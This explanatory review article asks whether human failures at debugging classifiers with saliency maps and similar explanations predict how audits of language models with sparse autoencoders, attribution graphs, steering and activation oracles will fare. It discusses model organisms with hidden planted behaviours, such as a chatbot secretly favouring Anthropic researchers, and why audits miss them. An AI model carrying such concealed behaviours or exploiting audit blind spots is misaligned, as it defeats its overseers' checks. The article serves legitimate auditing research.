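# Do human limits in debugging with explanations carry over to audits of frontier language models?

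## What an explanation-based audit is and which tools it uses

In machine learning, an audit is a search of a trained model for undesired behaviours or objectives that nobody has told the auditor about. In an explanation-based audit, the auditor examines both the model's answers and some account of what produced them, such as an image with the influential regions highlighted, a list of the words that mattered, or a description of the model's internal state. Researchers developed such accounts for image and text classifiers during the 2010s and then tested them on people, with mostly discouraging results. They now have newer tools for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and disagree about whether the earlier results predict how audits with these tools will go.

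An engineer might be given a network that sorts patients into five bone-age categories from hand radiographs. In the training data, every radiograph of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag, and the network has learned to answer "pre-puberty" when the tag is present. She has not been told about the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built classifiers like this to test explanation methods in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Similarly, an auditor might be given a chatbot that gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI developer Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this for *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours.

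The two jobs are broadly the same: the model has an unknown fault that ordinary testing does not expose, and someone must use an explanation to reach a verdict. The engineer will not find the fault from an accuracy score if the test images carry the same tags, and the auditor will not find it by chatting with the language model unless she happens to introduce herself as an Anthropic researcher. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The chatbot's favouritism does not strictly fit that definition, since there is no label to predict, but the chatbot's output also depends on something that should not matter.

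The differences are large, though. The bone-age network has five possible outputs, whereas a language model takes any text and returns any text. The auditor must therefore decide what to ask before she has anything to explain, and her verdict must describe what is wrong rather than just approve or reject the model. She also has more ways to examine the model. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, let her write the instructions that precede a conversation, keep up a long exchange, or force the model to begin its reply with words she chooses. White-box tools let her read or change the model's internals. She may belong to a team of experts with days to spend, or the auditor may be an investigator agent, a language model that plans and runs an audit by itself with a given set of tools.

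### Tools for classifiers

A saliency map, also called a feature attribution, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest version takes the derivative of the network's score for one class with respect to every pixel:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here S(x) is the score for a label such as "pre-puberty" on radiograph x. Pixels with a large derivative appear bright, so if the network relies on the tag, the tag should be bright. Refinements include SmoothGrad, which averages the derivative over many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients, which adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals, that none of these methods shows how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer.

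LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, produces a surrogate: a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. The method divides an image into patches, or a text into words, and makes many copies with a random selection of them greyed out or deleted. It runs the original classifier f on each copy s and then fits a linear model g that minimises

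Σ w(s) · (f(s) − g(s))², with w(s) = exp(−d(x, s)²/σ²)

The weight w(s) shrinks as the distance d between the copy and the original x grows, so near-identical copies count most. σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The linear model may use only a fixed number of patches or words, which keeps it short enough to read. Its coefficients are the explanation, showing which patches raised or lowered the score for "pre-puberty". Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, since a feature that matters around one radiograph may not matter for the network in general. The choice of patches also limits what the linear model can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

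A concept activation score measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. In TCAV, the version that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the user collects images that show the concept (hospital tags, say) and others that do not, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's internal activations. The direction that separates the sets represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small move in that direction raises the network's output for the class. Adebayo and colleagues also tested training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a given prediction.

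### Tools for language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Most of the newer tools start from activations rather than the input. Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

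A sparse autoencoder (SAE) deals with this by rewriting an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It is a small network with two steps:

encoding: z = ReLU(Eh + b)

decoding: ĥ = Dz

E and D are matrices that the SAE learns, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is usually several times as long as h. Each of its entries is one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction in activation space that goes with that feature. Training runs over activations from a large body of text and minimises

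loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, a count has no useful gradient to train on. Designers also tend to fix each column of D at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking z and scaling up D, without making z any sparser.

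Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let h = (2.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4) and let the dictionary have eight features. The encoder returns zero for five of them and 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for the rest, whose directions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The decoder then gives

ĥ = 2.0·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 1.0·(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5·(0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4)

This misses h by 0.1 in two places, for a squared error of 0.02. The active features sum to 3.5, so with λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.02 + 0.035 = 0.055.

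The features have no labels at first, so an automated pipeline gathers the texts on which each feature is most active and infers a short label from them. If the three labels were "mentions of Anthropic", "requests for feedback" and "praise", an auditor who found them together at the start of the chatbot's reply would have only a lead, because the labels are guesses from examples and a list of active features does not show that one caused another. She would also have to find them among many others. For their SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 generic questions through each model, took the 50 strongest features at every token, and used a language model to discard the tokens whose features shared no common theme.

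An attribution graph is a diagram of how internal features influenced one another, and the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds the graph from a replacement model, in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the processing within each layer. The transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the perceptrons compute. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* then calculates the direct effect of every active feature and input token on the other features and on the output, and adds error nodes for whatever the replacement fails to capture. With the chatbot, an auditor would hope to find a path from the word "Anthropic" through a feature for the user's employer to a feature for praise. The raw graph can have too many nodes and edges to read until someone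 prunes or clusters it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that such graphs partially reveal the steps behind an output.

Steering goes beyond description, because the auditor changes an activation and watches what happens to the model's behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v represents some trait, and α sets the strength of the push. A common way to compute v is to take pairs of prompts or responses that differ in one respect and subtract one side's activations from the other's. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with honest and dishonest responses, added the resulting vector at every token position of one layer, and showed the auditor the normal and steered replies together. With an SAE, the auditor can use a feature's column of D as v and turn "praise" up or down. If the chatbot's reviews change accordingly, she has causal evidence, which a saliency map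 alone does not provide.

The auditor must still interpret the labels, diagrams or altered replies that these tools produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) makes this criticism of SAEs and attribution graphs, and two recent tools return sentences instead. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The auditor supplies the activations and asks, for example, what the model has inferred about the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training as a combination of questions and answers, yes-or-no tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the tokens that came before or after the activations it received. The paper also describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from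 the activations and base its answer on that text. The auditor then learns nothing she could not have learned by reading the conversation.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text without needing a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method. Like an SAE, an NLA encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but the encoding is prose. One language model turns the activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The pair is trained with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction match the original as closely as possible. Nobody supplies correct descriptions, so the training rewards text that lets the second model rebuild the activation, and that text is not necessarily true.

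### Confirming, revealing and predicting

An explanation tool can be good for confirming a fault that the auditor already suspects but useless for revealing one that she doesn't. An engineer who has heard about hospital tags can pick a tagged radiograph, compute the saliency map for "pre-puberty" and check whether it highlights the tag, which is roughly the procedure that Adebayo and colleagues recommend. Without that suspicion, she may look only at untagged radiographs, where no map can highlight a tag, and TCAV cannot score a concept that she has not thought of.

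Much the same is true of the chatbot. An auditor who suspects favouritism hardly needs white-box tools, because she can submit the same draft twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as an employee of another company, and compare the replies. The hard part is thinking to run that test. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise say that choosing the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is harder than checking it. Different tools suit these two tasks. Barez and colleagues say that researchers designed SAEs for open exploration, and consider methods fitted to a named concept more direct once the auditor knows what she is looking for.

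An explanation may also have to help people predict how the model would respond to changed inputs, such as whether the network would still answer "pre-puberty" if someone cropped the tag out or pasted it onto an adult's radiograph, or whether the chatbot would praise a former Anthropic researcher. A LIME surrogate gives such predictions, but only for inputs close to the one it explains. An engineer who has confirmed that the tag matters may still not know whether another hospital's tag would have the same effect. Predictions have the practical advantage that anyone can check them by running the model, without knowing beforehand what is wrong with it.

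### Planted faults as ground truth

Scoring an attempt to reveal a fault is harder, because the scorer has to know which faults the model has, and nobody knows that for a deployed model. If the auditor reports nothing, the model may be sound or she may have missed a fault, and even if she reports a real fault, others may remain.

Researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to the training images, trained the network on them, and then verified that it had learned the fault. To calculate its spurious score, they took untagged images that the network did not classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and measured how often the classification switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1. The normal network is also necessary because false alarms can't be counted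 without it.

A model organism, named after the laboratory animals of biology, is a language model with a deliberately planted behaviour. In an auditing game, auditors who do not know the planted behaviour try to find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, come close to combining the two opening cases. They planted biases by patient gender, age and race in language models that answer medical questions, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Their check, which resembles the spurious score, compares how often the model gives the biased answer on case descriptions that contain the trigger and on matching ones that do not. A successful organism gives the biased answer often when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.

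Planted faults let researchers measure uplift, which is how much more successful an auditor is with a tool than without it. Uplift is a stricter test than checking whether the tool's output contains the right clue. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces the right evidence but the agent using it does no better.

The answer key is incomplete because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had. An auditor can therefore report a real problem and still fail to name the planted one. The method also assumes, as Wang and colleagues point out, that the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for conclusions about the tools to carry over. They want evidence that the planting has not damaged the model's general abilities, and that its prose and activations do not show obvious traces of the extra training.

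### Three views

One view is that the limits found in the user studies also apply to language models, because a person must still notice an unexpected fault in a large amount of plausible-looking evidence. Another is that expert auditors with newer tools avoid those limits, since they can question the model, intervene on its internals and follow a lead for days. A more radical view is that automated auditors should replace human inspection, because a large model generates more explanations than any team can read.

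The disagreement is partly about whether the difficulty lies in the human reader, in the tools, or in coming up with the right hypothesis, which would be hard for a person and an investigator agent alike. It is also about whether white-box tools work any better than well-chosen questions to the model, and whether success at finding planted behaviours predicts success at finding faults that nobody planted. Another dispute is over who checks an automated auditor, since its report is also a written explanation.

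## What user studies found when people debugged models with explanations

Explanations seemed to work in an early, small study. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

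Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate machine learning course, saw ten of the classifier's predictions about whether a photograph showed a wolf or a husky. Eight were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

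This is a large change, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some of the improvement may come from the second look, or from the hint in being asked the same question again. The two mistakes were also a strong clue, since 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations. The explanations of the snowy photographs also showed the fault clearly, so the students had to recognise an odd patch but hardly had to search for one.

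Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were not machine-learning experts. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", partly using headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version trained on cleaned-up posts scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. In one study, groups of 100 workers compared the two classifiers side by side and were generally good at picking the better one. They saw at most six documents, with at most six highlighted words per explanation. In the other study, workers marked words that looked irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the worse classifier without them. After three rounds of under four minutes each, it did much better on the web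 pages.

These tasks suited the explanations well. Anyone can see that an author's name has nothing to do with Christianity, and workers who compare two classifiers only have to decide which looks worse. An auditor, however, usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

### Quality testers and dog breeds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) set a harder task. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of the participants reported some experience of machine learning. Each question showed dogs of four breeds, with the classifier's label and a saliency map for each dog. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Participants rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from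 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

Some faults were easy to spot. One network was trained on random labels, another had its last layer wiped, and the normal network was given breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected the network in all three cases, mostly because its predicted labels were wrong, and rarely mentioned the maps.

The spurious signal was different. The researchers gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so that a network could classify the dogs by scenery. They used the same backgrounds in the test images, where the labels would presumably have looked fine. The mean ratings were as follows:

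| Saliency map | Normal network | Network that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that their participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. The results for integrated gradients support this, since people rated the faulty network slightly above the normal one. The conclusion seems too strong for the other two methods, where the faulty network scored about 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the normal one. With all three methods, most participants also said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The researchers put more weight on the spread of the ratings, because some people still recommended the faulty network and the group rejected it less firmly than it did the others.

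No group rated the networks without the maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed. Somebody who sees every beagle in the same canyon may become suspicious without a map. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the labels because they could judge dog breeds for themselves, and that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. Estimating bone age would be such a task for most people.

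A separate experiment without participants suggests that the maps did contain the evidence. The researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network still got 97% right on images of empty skies and forests. They then compared the maps from 15 explanation methods with a reference map built from the background alone. The similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. So the maps highlighted the background, but people who saw maps of a similar fault hesitated. This resembles what Sheshadri and colleagues later called the tool-to-agent gap, with people in place of agents.

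### When nobody names the signal

In the 2022 paper with the bone-age networks, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted three signals in the images: a hospital tag that reads "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They did this for bone age, arthritis grades in knee radiographs, and dog breeds. They then used the spurious score to identify networks that relied on a signal, which they call spurious. A network counted as normal only if it scored under the lower cut-off for all three signals and every class.

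They then defined three measures of how well a saliency method reveals the fault. Each one compares two maps:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of the same image without the signal. High values are bad, because an engineer who sees only such images would notice nothing unusual.
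- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of an image that does contain the signal. High values are bad here too, because the normal network then looks as guilty as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

The comparison uses the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high, on the grounds that unrelated natural photographs score below 0.005. For bone age, they report these values:

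| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
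| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlight the tag when an image contains it, but fail on the blur. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back from the output to the pixels, looks best at detecting the tag, but its maps hardly differ between the spurious and normal networks. The 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues helps explain why, as it found that randomising a network's upper layers barely changes the method's maps. A method so insensitive to what the network has learned cannot reveal much about a fault in it.

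The cause-for-concern row for the tag is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take it to mean that the methods give no sign of an unknown signal. This follows for guided backpropagation, but the values for the other three methods range from 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale or just above it. The two networks' maps therefore looked fairly different even on images without a tag, which should have counted in the methods' favour by the measure's own definition.

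An engineer might still miss the fault. Two normal networks with different random starting weights may also produce different maps, and the paper's tables give no figure for such a pair. The engineer also has only one network, so she can't compare its map with the one a normal network would have produced, and her map may not look wrong on its own.

The false-alarm values support the paper's pessimism better, and arguably go further than its conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues say that saliency maps can confirm a visible signal the engineer already suspects. Yet on bone age, the gradient map's similarity to the tag-only ideal is 0.56 for a normal network and 0.65 for the spurious one. On dog breeds, the normal network's map is slightly closer to the ideal, at 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer who saw a bright tag in that setting would learn very little about whether the network relied on it.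 She would learn more by cropping out the tag and running the network again.

Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. The researchers used a statistical test to check whether two sets of TCAV concept scores could come from the same distribution. When they tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the spurious network stood out and the normal network did not. TCAV again failed to detect the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the networks. They also tried ACE, which proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, so in principle the user would not have to think of the tag. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

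Training-point ranking depends on the choice of test image. In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues took 50 images with a spurious background and found that 91% of the most influential training examples also had such a background. Someone who looks at those examples might well notice the pattern, but only after choosing a test image that contains it. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the same class as the test image. In the 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues found that this share rises for spurious networks, so a user could mistake the fault for a sign of quality.

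### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. Their 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. They rated dog-breed networks on the same five-point scale, this time according to whether they would recommend deployment. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive an explicit warning about possible spurious signals (the unblinded group) and told the others nothing (the blinded group). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, as a control, only the network's predictions. These are the median ratings, with a star where the paper reports a statistically significant effect:

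| Explanation | Blinded, normal network | Blinded, spurious network | Unblinded, normal network | Unblinded, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Blinded participants rated the spurious network 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without one. Only unblinded participants who saw TCAV explanations rated it 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't already know about the signal, and that only TCAV is effective even when the user does.

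The starred results point to the more limited conclusion that SmoothGrad and TCAV gave some information to blinded participants, who had not heard about the spurious signal. It made them less confident in the spurious network, but they did not reject it. All three explanations significantly lowered blinded participants' ratings of the spurious network, by a point compared with the control. With training examples this means little, because the normal network's rating also fell by a point. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, blinded participants rated the normal network a 4 and the spurious one a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4.

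The differences are small for medians on a five-point scale, and one control result is odd. Unblinded participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious network above the normal one, which suggests that a median can move by a point for no good reason. How much a drop from 4 to 3 matters also depends on what the tester does next. A tester with doubts might ask for more images or delay the release until someone had investigated. The study ended with the rating, so it could not measure whether doubt would have led anyone to find the tag.

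### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may hold more evidence of unknown signals than these results suggest. They objected that the 2022 measures use a different scale for each type of explanation, which rules out direct comparison. Their alternative replaces the human user with a second machine-learning model, here called the judge, which looks at an explanation and guesses whether it came from a spurious or a clean network. With equal numbers of both, a well-trained judge has an average loss of about

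loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations from spurious networks, explanations from clean networks)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures, in bits, how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The approximation needs a better judge than Cardozo and colleagues could usually train, so they report the judge's accuracy as their score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

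They used two sets of simple synthetic images of shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise in one class. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks, used explanations from 70 of each to train the judge, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Images from other classes without the signal should be the hardest for the judge, since nothing about them is obviously relevant to the fault. With integrated-gradients maps, the judge's accuracy on these images was still between 0.59 and 0.69 for one image set and at least 0.98 for the other. With influential training examples, its accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.86 across both sets. It did worst with an automatic concept method, at 0.56 to 0.65.

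These experiments also cast doubt on the similarity scale. In the set where the judge identified the small square without error, the cause-for-concern value for the maps was 0.83, which counts as high similarity. In a test with artificial explanations, Cardozo and colleagues found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, against 1.000 for perfect maps. Similarity values evidently depend heavily on the kind of image, so the values of 0.35 to 0.39 for bone age do not firmly support either the pessimistic reading or the more favourable one.

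The word "unknown" in Cardozo and colleagues' claim is too strong, because the judge had been trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, half of which had exactly the fault it then had to detect. They acknowledge that the judge needs sufficient prior knowledge. An engineer with a single network has no such collection, and could assemble one only for faults she had already thought of. They also did not test people. They say the information is often imperceptible to humans based on looking at the maps themselves, but a person with the same training as the judge might see some of it. The experiment does establish that a reader's failure to notice anything in an explanation is weak evidence that nothing is there.

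### Errors next to a perfectly accurate explanation

Saliency maps and LIME surrogates only approximate what a network does, so a user may fail because the explanation is inaccurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out that cause by using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some saw the coefficients, which describe the model completely and exactly, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and everyone within an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions.

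The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, a flaw visible in its coefficients. It therefore badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting the model's output. Yet people who saw coefficients corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants with a model made worse estimates than those without one, and seeing the coefficients made their estimates worse still. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, had similar results.

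The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on display had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some of the 800 participants a message in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again made smaller corrections when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown.

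The study tests auditing indirectly, because participants were correcting individual prices rather than looking for a fault in the model. Still, it shows that an accurate explanation can distract people from the input that exposes a fault, and that a change in procedure can undo the harm. The authors suggest that designers hide a model's internals until the user asks for them, and ask users for their own judgement first.

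Three other studies are also discouraging, as Adebayo and colleagues summarise them. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) reported similar difficulties with deep networks to those that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found with linear models. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found in a large study that saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

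### What the participants could not do

Most of these participants were not experts, and even those who knew machine learning had no particular experience of finding hidden faults. Most of the 54 quality testers had used machine learning before, but only 51 of the 200 people in the later study were researchers or practitioners. Adebayo and colleagues report medians for the whole group, so it is unclear whether those 51 did any better. The apartment studies deliberately recruited laypeople.

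Participants also had little time and material. The quality testers answered 22 questions in an online survey, each about a few images of dogs. They couldn't spend a week studying one network or discuss a strange map with a colleague. A signal that seems ambiguous in four images may be obvious in four hundred, although someone would still have to look through them.

More importantly, the participants could not test the models on images of their own choosing, because the researchers picked the images. A participant who suspected that a model was relying on the canyon background could not ask for a beagle on a beach, or paste the canyon behind a pug to see whether the label changed. Adebayo and colleagues used essentially this second test to verify that their networks had learned the planted signals. Among the studies with detailed results, the closest to such an intervention was Ribeiro and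 colleagues' word-deletion task, where the participants' choices changed the classifier and the results were good.

The apartment experiments show how useful this freedom can be. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the same coefficients as their participants, saw that the model assigned an unreasonable value to extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a black-box model. However, they had also built the model, which had at most eight coefficients.

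## The view that the same limits apply to audits of language models

In the apartment studies, people made mistakes even when they could see a model's exact coefficients, so inaccurate explanations can't be the only reason users miss faults. Those who expect the same limits in audits of language models think most of the difficulty comes from the task. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs may well describe a model better than saliency maps do, but the auditor still has to notice something unexpected in their output.

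The argument combines points from several groups of researchers and has four steps:

1. The auditor does not know what the fault is, so she cannot go straight to the evidence for it.
2. Her tool returns many items, and most of them look like something the model could plausibly be using.
3. Some innocent items look suspicious.
4. A readable account feels like understanding, so she may accept a wrong explanation or stop looking too early.

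The same argument applies to tools other than saliency maps. Just as the engineer may look only at untagged radiographs, an auditor who has not considered that the model might favour Anthropic may collect SAE features only from conversations that don't mention Anthropic, and the relevant features may then stay at zero. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make the general point that a tool that analyses a model on a dataset can only show how the model handles what the dataset contains. An attribution graph is even narrower because it covers a single prompt.

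Steering is a partial exception, because the auditor can amplify a feature that no prompt has activated, but she must still choose which one. If anything, the number of items is a bigger problem with the newer tools. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller chatbot models. A heat map contains thousands of scores, but a person can take it in at a glance, whereas the auditor has to read feature labels one at a time.

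Both kinds of tool can make innocent items look suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient maps highlighted the hospital tag for normal networks almost as much as for faulty ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable example for a translation model that renders "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose "el" could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". The neuron shows a bias if it stands for "doctor", because the model is then inferring gender from profession, but not if it stands for "male", because it then only expresses the person's gender. Only sentences about women doctors, or about men in other jobs, would tell the two apart.

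There is less evidence that readable accounts make auditors overconfident, although the apartment studies suggest that they do. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of research on model internals. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. Lee and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They think interpretability could become a form of model evaluation, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that many current claims fall short.

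### Fifty features and one fault

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much trouble the innocent items can cause. A tool lists 50 features, and one of them is relevant to the fault. The auditor flags the relevant feature with probability 0.8 and each innocent one with probability 0.1. On average she makes 0.8 correct flags and 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 false ones, so the chance that a given flag is right is

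0.8 / (0.8 + 4.9) ≈ 0.14

Now suppose that someone gives her a hint, for example that the model treats some users differently from others. The hint lets her dismiss most of the innocent features, and the probability of a false flag falls to 0.01. The figure rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.49), or about 62%. The table adds two variations:

| Case (all numbers invented) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
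|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features, no hint | 0.8 | 4.9 | 14% |
| 50 features, no hint, relevant feature always flagged | 1.0 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 50 features, with the hint | 0.8 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 500 features, with the hint | 0.8 | 4.99 | 14% |

Making the auditor better at recognising the relevant feature hardly helps, because she makes nearly all of her errors on the other 49. Making the list ten times as long cancels the benefit of the hint. Even if the model were sound and all 50 features were harmless, an auditor without a hint would flag at least one in more than 99% of cases, assuming she judges each feature independently.

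The false discovery rate is the share of reported findings that are wrong. Here it is 86% without the hint. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways of validating sparse autoencoder (SAE) features controls this rate. These include reading the examples that activate a feature most strongly, scoring its label automatically, correlating it with the task, and changing it to see how the output changes. Changing a feature does give evidence that it matters, but anyone who tests thousands of features will get some impressive results by chance.

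The example depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 rate of flagging innocent features. An expert who flags only one innocent feature in a hundred without any hint would already be at 62%. The true rate for people who read SAE features is unknown and probably varies a lot with the fault. "Mentions of Anthropic" would look odd in a review of an essay, but much less so if the essay were about AI companies.

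### Checking the flags

The main reply to the argument is that an auditor can question the model, whereas users of the classifiers in the earlier studies could not. A false flag then only requires an extra test, such as submitting the same draft under two employers' names. Suppose her tests confirm the relevant feature 90% of the time and wrongly confirm an irrelevant one 5% of the time (also invented numbers). On average, she would run fewer than six tests and get 0.72 correct findings and 0.245 false ones, so a confirmed flag would be right about 75% of the time.

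This works well for any flag she can turn into a question for the model. It doesn't help if the relevant feature isn't on the list, or if its label is too vague to suggest a question. She may then have to test the feature itself by switching it off or steering with it, which is less reliable.

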